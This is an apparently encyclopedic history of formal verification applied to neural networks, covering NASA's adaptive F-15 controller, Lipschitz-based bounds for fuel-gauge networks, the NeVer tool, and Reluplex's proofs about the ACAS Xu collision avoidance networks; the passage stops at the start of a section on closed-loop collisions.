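# Formal methods and machine learning safety: two decades of competitions, programmes, certification and dispute

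## Formal methods, neural networks and the two research communities

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying precisely what a computer system must or must not do and proving that it meets that specification. Unlike a test, which tries one input at a time, a proof covers every input the specification allows. Makers of chips, compilers and aircraft software have relied on such proofs for years. Since the early 2000s, some formal methods researchers have tried to provide the same assurance, or a weaker one, for systems with components that learned their behaviour from data, especially neural networks. Machine learning (ML) safety researchers, who study robustness, alignment and catastrophic risk from AI, have also wanted guarantees, though often of a different kind. Relations between the two groups have ranged from joint grants to open dispute.

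Alan Turing worked on both subjects. In 1948 he described simple networks that could learn, and in 1949 he proved, instruction by instruction, that a small program for computing factorials was correct. The two fields then developed separately. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) wrote that there had been almost no links between them until very recently.

### How a proof about software works

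According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. It returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete input on which the system violates the property.

Most work in formal methods uses four techniques. Model checking explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach, which suits hardware because a chip has a finite number of states. In theorem proving, a person builds the proof with a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), and a small trusted program checks every step. Abstract interpretation runs a program on approximations, such as a range for each variable instead of a single value, that always include everything the real program could do. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving checks whether any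 assignment of values meets a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To prove a property with SMT, the user writes its negation as a constraint, and the property is proved if no assignment meets the constraints.

In ordinary software, for example, aircraft makers run Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, on control code written in C. It proves that no execution of the program will cause a run-time error, such as overflowing a number or reaching outside an array. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that Astrée can handle programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms, and presents this as the standard that verification of machine learning has to meet.

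Rice's theorem, a basic result about what computers can decide, implies that no tool can decide such questions for every program. A tool must therefore rely on human help, handle only some programs, or sometimes fail to confirm a correct program. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query one way or the other. Astrée is sound and incomplete. When its ranges come out too wide, it warns of an error that cannot occur, and an engineer has to check the warning.

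Papers define soundness and completeness slightly differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) classes a bogus counterexample as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) classes it as a failure of soundness. Nobody disputes that a false proof is the worst thing a verifier can produce. The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) award 10 points for a correct answer and none for giving up, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer.

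A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as an aircraft or a car is safe enough for a stated use. A proof about the system's software can be part of that evidence, alongside test results and operating records, but even a flawless proof does not show that the system is safe.

### The verification query

The networks that researchers have verified are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network is a stack of layers, each a list of numbers. To get from one layer to the next, it multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and then replaces every negative result with zero. The last operation is the ReLU, the function max(0, x). In symbols, layer i computes

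zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

usually without the ReLU at the final layer. Training chooses the weights W and the constants b. After that the network is a fixed function f from input lists to output lists, with no loops and nothing harder in it than multiplication and addition. It is, in other words, a program, if not one that any person would write.

Liu and colleagues state the general verification query in one line. Given a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, show that

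for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

For a collision avoidance network, X might hold every situation in which the other aircraft is far away, and Y the outputs that do not raise an alarm. For an image classifier, X might hold every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in a given photograph by at most some small ε, and Y the outputs that give the photograph's label the highest score. This second query expresses local robustness, the property that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. Machine learning researchers call an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network get it wrong an adversarial example. An adversarial example within the ε limit is a counterexample to local robustness, so both communities were looking for the same thing.

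A toy case shows how the tools work. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU neurons, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. The query is whether the output is at most 1.5 for all x between −1 and 1, which it is. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the values cannot exceed. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. This is too loose to prove the 1.5 limit, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never large together. If the query is split at x = 0, then in each half one neuron is zero and the other is at most 1, so the sum is also at most 1. Splitting a query until the bounds settle every piece is called branch and bound, and many current tools are elaborate versions of it.

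Urban and Miné point out that even complete methods usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. Strictly speaking, a great many published proofs therefore apply to an idealised version of the network that runs.

### Three obstacles

In ordinary safety-critical software, an engineer states a requirement, a programmer writes code for it, and a reviewer can trace each line back to it. A neural network is instead produced by partly random optimisation on a dataset, without written requirements. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) proposed including the data in the verification problem. Traditional verification shows that E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. For a learned model, Wing wrote D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for assumptions about the data, including data the model has not yet received.

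It is hard to justify a choice of D, the description of unseen data. The natural assumptions are the ones used to build the model, so a proof that relies on them risks being circular. Wing suggested checking D by separate statistical means, or starting from a description small enough for a person to inspect. A property needs to hold only for the data distributions that occur in the world, rather than every conceivable one, but the distributions that do occur are hard to write down.

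Some networks do not have this problem. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses a neural network in place of a very large table of rules, so the network could be checked against the table. This is probably a large part of why verification researchers return to ACAS Xu so often. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) distinguishes control applications of this type from learned applications that have no formal specification.

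The number of cases also makes verification hard. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once every ReLU's status is fixed, the network is a linear function, for which the query is routine. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

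Queries are usually easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, and bounds often show that a neuron never switches anywhere in X. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on the size of the input set and how the network was trained, as well as the number of neurons. Better algorithms and faster hardware can gradually reduce this obstacle, but they do much less for the other two.

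The last obstacle is that "recognises a pedestrian" has no formal definition. Seshia and colleagues asked what the specification would be for the part of a car that tells humans from other objects, and had no direct answer. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Albarghouthi observes that people use deep learning for these tasks because they cannot define them mathematically.

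Local robustness avoids the need to define a pedestrian by proving much less. It takes one labelled photograph as given and requires only that images close to it get the same answer. A network that consistently mistakes a certain pedestrian for a lamp post is still stable around that photograph, and the proof does not cover scenes that do not closely resemble a labelled photograph.

Seshia and colleagues preferred to specify the behaviour of the whole car. "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy to write and does not mention machine learning. The proof then covers the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the physical system it steers and senses. This approach seems better, but it shifts the difficulty to modelling the environment. They acknowledge that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic, and a model loose enough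 to include everything would produce too many spurious errors. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies the same problem as the main difference from ordinary software, since a conventional program runs on a known machine and a robot works in surroundings that its designer only partly knows.

In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018), Xiang, Musau and colleagues thought it unrealistic that anyone would ever verify every part of an autonomous vehicle. They put more hope in safety architectures, including runtime monitors. A runtime monitor is a simpler, checkable part that watches a learning-enabled component (one whose behaviour comes from training) and triggers a safe fallback. Several verification researchers, including Albarghouthi, now argue that specification is harder than verification.

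### Two communities

Formal methods researchers publish at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification (CAV) and the NASA Formal Methods Symposium. SIGPLAN's *Call for Papers, 38th International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV 2026)* (2025) lists correctness and technical depth first among its criteria for regular papers, and has separate categories for tools and industry reports. AI safety and machine learning models together make up one of its 17 listed topics. The NASA symposium focuses more on practice and charges no registration fee. Its *Call for Papers* asks for complete results in regular papers, which can present either case studies or theorems.

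The Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) exists to bring formal methods and AI researchers together. It grew out of two workshops, according to DMANET (2025), a mailing list for algorithms researchers, and remains small. The 2026 proceedings, *AI Verification*, contain 17 full papers and 4 competition contributions, chosen from 34 submissions.

NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where many ML safety researchers publish, are much larger than the formal methods conferences, and NeurIPS receives tens of thousands of submissions. Proofs also count as contributions there. NeurIPS (2026) has a contribution type for theory, and under its reviewing guidance referees should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments and are not expected to verify every line. The typical theorem at these conferences concerns a method or a class of models, and human readers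 judge it, whereas the typical result at CAV or SAIV is a tool that returns a verdict on one particular system.

Most machine learning papers support their claims with measurements. Wing called accuracy the field's gold standard, and Seshia and colleagues noted that machine learning researchers express their aims as costs or rewards to optimize, while formal methods researchers use conditions that are either true or false. A network that withstands nine attacks in ten may be an advance at NeurIPS, but a verification researcher would treat any successful attack as a counterexample to the claim that the network is robust.

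Work on alignment also appears on web forums, which have looser rules about form. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, launched in 2018, chose a website over a journal so that work could be published immediately and rated by readers. The forum's guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, invites any thought that one would raise with a colleague in the lab, although in 2021 only about 50 to 100 vetted members could post without review. An argument about how a future system might fail can count as a contribution there without a theorem or an experiment, while CAV has no obvious category for such work.

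The two communities also get their money from different places. In the United States, public agencies have long paid for much of the work on dependable software, and Wing traces a series of National Science Foundation programmes on trust in computing back to 2001. Alignment research relies more on philanthropy and AI companies. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, made over $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Governments now fund alignment research too. The UK AI Security Institute runs an alignment fund of over £27 million, whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

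Terms have spread between the two communities more easily than methods. Alignment researchers adopted the term "safety case" and cited the record of safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that their version differs from industrial practice in several significant ways, and that the record supports it only if they also adopt some of the industrial techniques.

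### Timeline of the ten cases

- 1999–2012: Engineers at NASA and elsewhere try to assure neural networks for flight control and fuel gauging.
- 2013–2023: AI safety organisations and formal methods researchers draw up joint agendas, and funders pay for joint work.
- 2017: Katz and colleagues prove properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks.
- From 2017: Machine learning researchers build image classifiers with certified robustness.
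- From 2017: DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs its Assured Autonomy programme.
- From 2020: Verification researchers hold a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, with a seventh edition in July 2026.
- From 2020: Aviation regulators and industry committees work out how to certify machine learning in aircraft.
- From 2020: Standards for self-driving cars put the safety case at their centre, and AI laboratories later adopt the idea.
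- 2024: A group of researchers proposes Guaranteed Safe AI, and sceptics dispute that it can work.
- 2026: Language models write software together with proofs that a proof assistant can check.

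## The first attempts: neural networks in flight control and fuel gauging, 1999 to 2012

Flight software needs evidence before it can fly, so aerospace engineers faced the problem of assuring neural networks earlier than most people. NASA wanted a network that would keep learning in flight to help a pilot land a damaged aircraft, while a maker of fuel gauges wanted one that learned on the ground and then never changed. Existing rules suited neither network. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, described neural networks as systems that "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification".

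### A controller that learns in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, a research programme begun with Boeing, flew neural networks on a heavily modified F-15. Its early version combined two networks. According to Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, one learned the aircraft's stability coefficients before flight and then kept its weights fixed, while the other adapted during flight. Their guidance for engineers concentrated on the fixed network, whose expected outputs can be computed in advance. They said research was under way for the adaptive network.

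In a later version, the adapting network acted directly on the controls. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe how it worked. A reference model turns the pilot's stick movements into the rotation the aircraft should make. A second model, of how the aircraft responds to its controls, runs in reverse to find the control surface positions that would produce this rotation. If a surface jams, the second model is wrong and the aircraft does not move as intended. An ordinary feedback controller corrects part of the error, and the network adds a further correction:

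U = WᵀB, where dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W).

B is a list of products of sensor readings, commands and constants, and W holds the weights. Z measures the tracking error, the gap between the intended and the actual motion. G sets how fast the weights change, and L keeps them from growing too large. At any one moment this function is very simple, much simpler than an image classifier, but it is difficult to deal with because W changes from one second to the next.

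Certification under DO-178B, the standard for airborne software, assumes that software in service behaves as it did in testing. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a learning controller is deterministic, so the same starting weights and inputs always produce the same behaviour. The obstacle is that its behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started, and testers cannot run through every possible flight. Pilots may also restart the learning in mid-air from a new starting point, and the controller may then settle on a worse solution.

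Learning also has to be fast, because a damaged aircraft may allow only a few seconds for it. Jacklin and colleagues describe controllers that learn a model of the aircraft from its responses to commands. This learning can go wrong once the controller flies well. Its commands then barely vary, so the sensors pick up mostly noise, and the learned model can decay towards zero.

### Stability proofs, limiters and error bars

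The main mathematical answer was Lyapunov analysis. An engineer defines an energy-like quantity that grows with the tracking error and the error in the weights, then proves that it cannot keep increasing, so the errors stay bounded. The F-15 controller had such a proof, but Jacklin and colleagues note that the theory doesn't give the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it, both of which a pilot would want to know.

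In related work, Edgar Fuller, Sampath Yerramalla and Bojan Cukic applied Lyapunov analysis to the learning process itself. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky, 2019) describes this work and equates stability in this sense with the absence of adversarial examples. That seems mistaken, because a network's weights can settle on a function that gives very different outputs for nearly identical inputs.

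For the flights themselves, NASA relied on a cruder safeguard. The worst failure the engineers considered was a "hardover", in which the network suddenly drives a control surface as far as it will go and holds it there. Their first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft crossed a fixed limit. In simulation it triggered at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of the roll axis, it never triggered.

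Larson and colleagues therefore added a "floating limiter", which places a window around the rate of change of the network's command. The command can move at full speed inside the window, but the window drifts slowly, so a sustained push in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then caps the command and stops the network from learning. If the push continues for a fraction of a second, the conventional controller takes over. In the same simulated failure, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

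To check the limiter, the engineers inserted a hardover at every half second of each simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They generally did not fly a test condition if a simulated failure put more than 80% of the design limit load on the airframe. In one flight test, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, they locked part of the tail in place, and the aircraft's response closely matched the simulation.

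The limiter was in effect a runtime monitor, and most of the safety argument depended on it. Nobody had to understand what the network had learned, only how much harm it could do before the limiter cut in. The evidence for the limiter came from simulation, though, and one drawback was that it switched the network off almost at once in some simulated runs with the largest failures.

Johann Schumann, a NASA researcher who worked on several of these studies, also tried to measure how far to trust the network from moment to moment. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* used Bayesian statistics to calculate an error bar for each output from the network's weights and training data. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the correct value lies inside the bar 95% of the time. In a simulation of an undamaged F-15, the bar widened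 briefly after a pilot command, then narrowed as the network adapted. When a control surface jammed, the bar became much wider, and in a case close to the limit of stability the output oscillated widely.

The tool detected trouble, but confidence was lowest when the aircraft was most damaged, which is when the pilot most needs the network. A warning at that point leaves a choice between the network's correction, which may be wrong, and a conventional controller designed for an intact aircraft.

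### A guaranteed bound between grid points

Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at Goodrich's fuel systems business in Vermont, worked on an easier problem and got a much stronger result. A European patent on his method, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), has a priority date of 16 December 1999. He presented the method to neural network researchers in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001).

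The quantity of fuel in an aircraft tank depends on the height and tilt of the fuel surface. Gauges traditionally store this relation in a look-up table, which becomes unwieldy as the number of inputs grows. A trained neural network can replace the table in far less space. In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argued that a trained network of this kind is just a function and should be no harder to certify than the table. In Zakrzewski's view, people called networks unpredictable because they confused operation with training, which can be unpredictable.

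Testing the function at a grid of points says nothing, by itself, about the gaps between them. Zakrzewski closed the gaps with a Lipschitz constant, a number K that limits how steeply the function f can rise or fall:

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖ for all inputs v and z.

K can be calculated from the weights and the steepest slope of the activation function, the curve applied at each neuron. Take a network with one input and two neighbouring test points, a and b, at a distance h from each other. Anywhere between them, f must lie within

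(f(a) + f(b))/2 ± Kh/2.

If the outputs at the two points are 100 and 102, h is 1 and K is 4, then every input between them gives an output between 99 and 103. A finer grid gives tighter limits. With several inputs, the grid divides the allowed range into small boxes, and the lowest and highest limits over all the boxes hold for the whole range.

The same approach bounds the difference between the network and the table. For each box, the calculation takes the average difference at the corners and adds allowances for how far the slopes of the two functions differ and how quickly those slopes can change. The resulting bound holds for every input in the range, yet requires only a finite number of evaluations. In terms of the verification query, X is the table's input range, Y is an acceptable error, and the table is the specification.

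*Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the method to networks that estimate a quantity, such as fuel mass, from noisy sensors. Here the guarantee holds relative to a computer simulation of the tank and its sensors. If the simulation is wrong, the network can be wrong too, even if the proof is valid.

The grid also required a lot of computation. With a hundred points along each axis, three inputs require a million evaluations and six require a trillion. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, acknowledged that this exponential growth restricted the method to problems with few inputs, and investigated random sampling instead. Sampling requires much less computation, but it gives statistical confidence rather than a guarantee.

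Zakrzewski appears to have stayed with the subject for 25 years. *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, EUROCAE's page for its working group on European standards for AI in aviation, lists a Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products as secretary. Zakrzewski's patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, filed in 2004, names the same company, in the same Vermont town as the Goodrich business. This is almost certainly the same person, although the identification is based on the name and employer.

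### Safety criteria and agents that check themselves

Other researchers approached the problem from safety engineering and from agent theory. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly proposed safety criteria for neural networks in 2003. Brian Taylor, who co-wrote the 2003 survey of verification research, edited a 2006 volume on verifying and validating neural networks.

Diana Gordon-Spears studied agents that verify themselves again after learning changes them, which is the natural response to the F-15 problem. These systems had discrete states, however, while the networks in flight controllers and fuel gauges compute with continuous quantities. For this reason, Pulina and Tacchella judged the results unsuitable for their own networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, but they borrowed the term "repair" for correcting a system that fails verification.

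### The first automatic verifier

At CAV in 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa defined a network as safe if its output stays between two fixed limits for every allowed input. Their test case was a network that used the angles of six joints in an industrial robot arm to predict the position of the end of the arm along one axis. The network had three hidden neurons, and training it on 141 examples took 0.64 seconds.

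Each hidden neuron applied the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, instead of the ReLU. Exact reasoning about such curves is undecidable in general, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes. The logistic function never has a slope above 1/4, so over a step of width p it rises by at most p/4. Their tool, NeVer, then worked as follows:

1. Replace each curve with boxes of width p. The resulting abstract network outputs ranges, which always include the real network's output.
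2. Ask a constraint solver whether any allowed input could take the abstract network outside the limits.
3. If there is no such input, stop. The real network is safe.
4. If there is one, run the real network on it. If the real output is also outside the limits, stop and report a counterexample.
5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, a product of the coarse boxes. Make p smaller and return to step 1.

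All the training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the network's predictions were very accurate on average. Yet NeVer found inputs for which the predictions fell outside that range, and even outside 0.55 metres. The tightest range NeVer could prove was 0.575 metres either side of the centre, which took 11 rounds and about six seconds.

Solving took much less time when it started with a coarse approximation. For one easy query on a network with three hidden neurons, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p at 0.5 and about 27 hours with p at 0.005.

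Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples for repair. They added one to the training data, labelled with the correct answer from a simulator, and trained a new network, for which they could prove a range of 0.4 metres. A second round reduced this to 0.355 metres, almost the target. Adding random examples instead helped less. When no simulator is available, the tool can label the examples with the network's own answers, and this automatic version reached 0.45 metres. Retraining sometimes invalidated a guarantee that NeVer had already proved, so each new network needed a new proof.

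Pulina and Tacchella believed that they were the first to investigate formal verification of this kind of machine learning. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), which they wrote with Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, credited Zakrzewski with the first analytical method but said that it did not involve algorithmic verification. This distinction is rather weak, since Zakrzewski's patent contains flowcharts for a program that does the checking. Pulina and Tacchella added a general solver that searches for violations, an idea that most later tools used.

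*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post by a programming languages researcher, raises a more basic objection. A programmer can keep the output within a range by adding a line of code that clips it, and can calculate a robot arm's position from its joint angles using ordinary geometry, without any learning. Both points seem right. Clipping would not make a wrong answer more accurate, but the property that NeVer proved did not require accuracy either.

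### Why the work stayed small, and what came back

Hains and colleagues counted about two papers a year on the safety of neural networks between 2003 and 2014. One reason there were so few was that engineers kept networks out of critical systems because nobody could assure them, which in turn left little demand for assurance. Engineers usually had alternatives too. Jacklin and colleagues recommended considering gain scheduling before using a learning system. In gain scheduling, the flight computer switches between controller settings that engineers have worked out in advance.

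The methods did not scale either. According to Leofante and colleagues, the networks in the early automated work had tens of neurons. Machine learning researchers were meanwhile moving on to networks with millions of weights.

Interest revived after 2014, when machine learning researchers found adversarial examples for even the best image classifiers. Hains and colleagues counted 16 papers in 2017. Pulina and Tacchella had already begun to study "local safety", an early form of local robustness. Local robustness had attracted little notice when applied to robot arms, but it now became the standard property to verify. Researchers again used Lipschitz constants to guarantee it. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* returned to the problem of spurious counterexamples. It replaces a large network with a smaller approximation and refines the approximation whenever it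 produces a spurious counterexample.

Researchers have given much less attention to NASA's original question of how to assure a network whose weights change during flight. Reluplex and most later verifiers assume fixed weights.

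## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision avoidance network

The first robot arm network that Pulina and Tacchella verified had three hidden neurons. In 2017 Katz and colleagues applied their method, Reluplex, to 45 networks with 300 neurons each, built for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system. Reluplex proved most of the properties they tried, and researchers have tested new verifiers on the same networks ever since. In 2022 a different kind of analysis found that an aircraft following the networks' advice could still collide.

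### A table too big for avionics

Large commercial aircraft have to carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is the family of systems meant to succeed it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices whose results are partly random. They calculated the cost of each possible advisory in each situation and stored these costs in a lookup table. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ACAS X estimates the situation every second and looks up the cost of each action.

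The ACAS Xu table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed two ways to shrink it. One splits the table into smaller tables and removes the redundancy, and the other trains a neural network to approximate the table's values. Early results suggested that the network was no less safe than the table, and that it sometimes did better because its output varies smoothly between table entries. To speed up each lookup, a later version replaced the single network with 45 small ones, which together take up less than 3 MB.

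Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, in seconds
- the previous advisory

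There is one network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

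Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient. Two of those colleagues, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on the compression, so the team included people who knew what the networks were supposed to do.

### Two of the ten properties

The team wrote ten properties, each in the form of the verification query. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. In that case, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold:

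if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network should then advise a turn:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest score.

The angles are in radians, so a ψ of 3.10 or more means that the intruder is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction.

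Both properties are weaker than they may sound. Property 1 limits one score but does not determine which advisory the network chooses, and property 3 allows a turn in either direction.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems made up of linear equations and limits on variables. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break the limits. It repeatedly moves a variable back within its limits, which changes other variables through the equations. If it cannot change a variable directly, it first rearranges the equations so that it can, a step called a pivot. It stops when every variable is within its limits, or when one cannot be moved back, which proves that no solution exists.

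The weighted sums in a network are linear, but the ReLUs are not. To avoid working through every combination of active and inactive neurons, Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for its value before the ReLU and f for its value after it, and lets the two disagree for a while. The search runs as follows:

1. Write down the network, the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property.
2. Use simplex to bring every variable within its limits, ignoring the ReLUs.
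3. Look for a neuron where f differs from max(0, b). If there is none, the current values are a counterexample, so stop.
4. Otherwise repair the neuron by changing b or f, and return to step 2, because the repair may have pushed other variables out of bounds.
5. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where b is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0, and search each separately.
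6. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

The absolute value network from the first section is small enough to follow by hand. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. To prove that y is at most 1, Reluplex looks for a solution with y > 1. The constraints are

b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, f₁ ≥ 0, f₂ ≥ 0, y > 1.

Suppose all the variables start at zero. Then y is too small, so simplex raises f₁ to, say, 1.2, and y rises with it. The first neuron is now wrong because b₁ is still 0. Raising b₁ to 1.2 also raises x to 1.2, which is above its limit. If x goes back to 1, b₁ and f₁ no longer match. Lowering f₁ to 1 makes y too small, and raising f₂ to make up the difference breaks the second neuron, because b₂ is −1 and f₂ should be 0. The repairs keep repeating because the constraints have no solution.

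Reluplex then splits on the sign of x. As with branch and bound, only one neuron is active in each half, so y equals x or −x and cannot exceed 1. Both cases contradict y > 1, so the property holds.

Katz and colleagues use the same network as their running example, but they look for something that exists: an input between 0 and 1 whose output is at least 0.5. A few repairs lead to x = 0.5 without any split. (They describe the network as always returning its input unchanged, which is true only if the input isn't negative.)

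On the real networks, most of the savings came from tracking bounds. Reluplex records every tighter bound that the equations imply, and after splits on about 10% of the neurons, these bounds often fixed all the other neurons as active or inactive. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits was the cause, it undoes the last three at once.

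Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries that all had solutions. With four hours per query, two of the four SMT solvers found none and the other two found two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, found three. Reluplex found all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

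They then ran the ten properties, which took about ten days of computing time in total:

| Property | Situation and requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 |
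| 3 | Intruder close and head-on: advise a turn | Proved for 42 networks | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: advise a turn | Proved for 42 networks | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
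| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | Refuted for 1 network | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 network | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | Proved for 1 network | 6 |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 open.

The team drew opposite conclusions from the two refuted properties. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team decided that the networks were fine. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it even when the intruder is far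 away. This explanation is sensible, but it means that the engineers learned what they wanted from the system partly by seeing a property fail. Writing the right properties was not straightforward, even for a network with a complete table to copy.

The team also tested local robustness on one network, around five arbitrary inputs. For one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. The largest neighbourhood it verified took about four hours. Global robustness requires the outputs to stay close for every pair of nearby inputs. Checking it takes two copies of the network in one query, which Reluplex could do only for small networks.

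Katz and several of the same colleagues followed Reluplex with Marabou in 2019. Marabou keeps the simplex-based search, accepts piecewise linear functions other than the ReLU and can split a query across several processors. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

Verification has become much faster since then, mostly through tools that use bound propagation and branch and bound. In the 2025 competition, the ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances, with properties 1 to 4 tested on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each tool had 116 seconds per instance, or six hours for the whole set. Ladner and colleagues kept the same instances and time limit in 2026. They also list two new benchmarks derived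 from ACAS Xu. These use a newer specification format that can relate several networks, or several runs of the same network, in one query.

### Collisions in the closed loop

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single run of a single network. An encounter involves many runs. Each second, both aircraft move, the inputs change, and a new advisory may switch the system to a different network.

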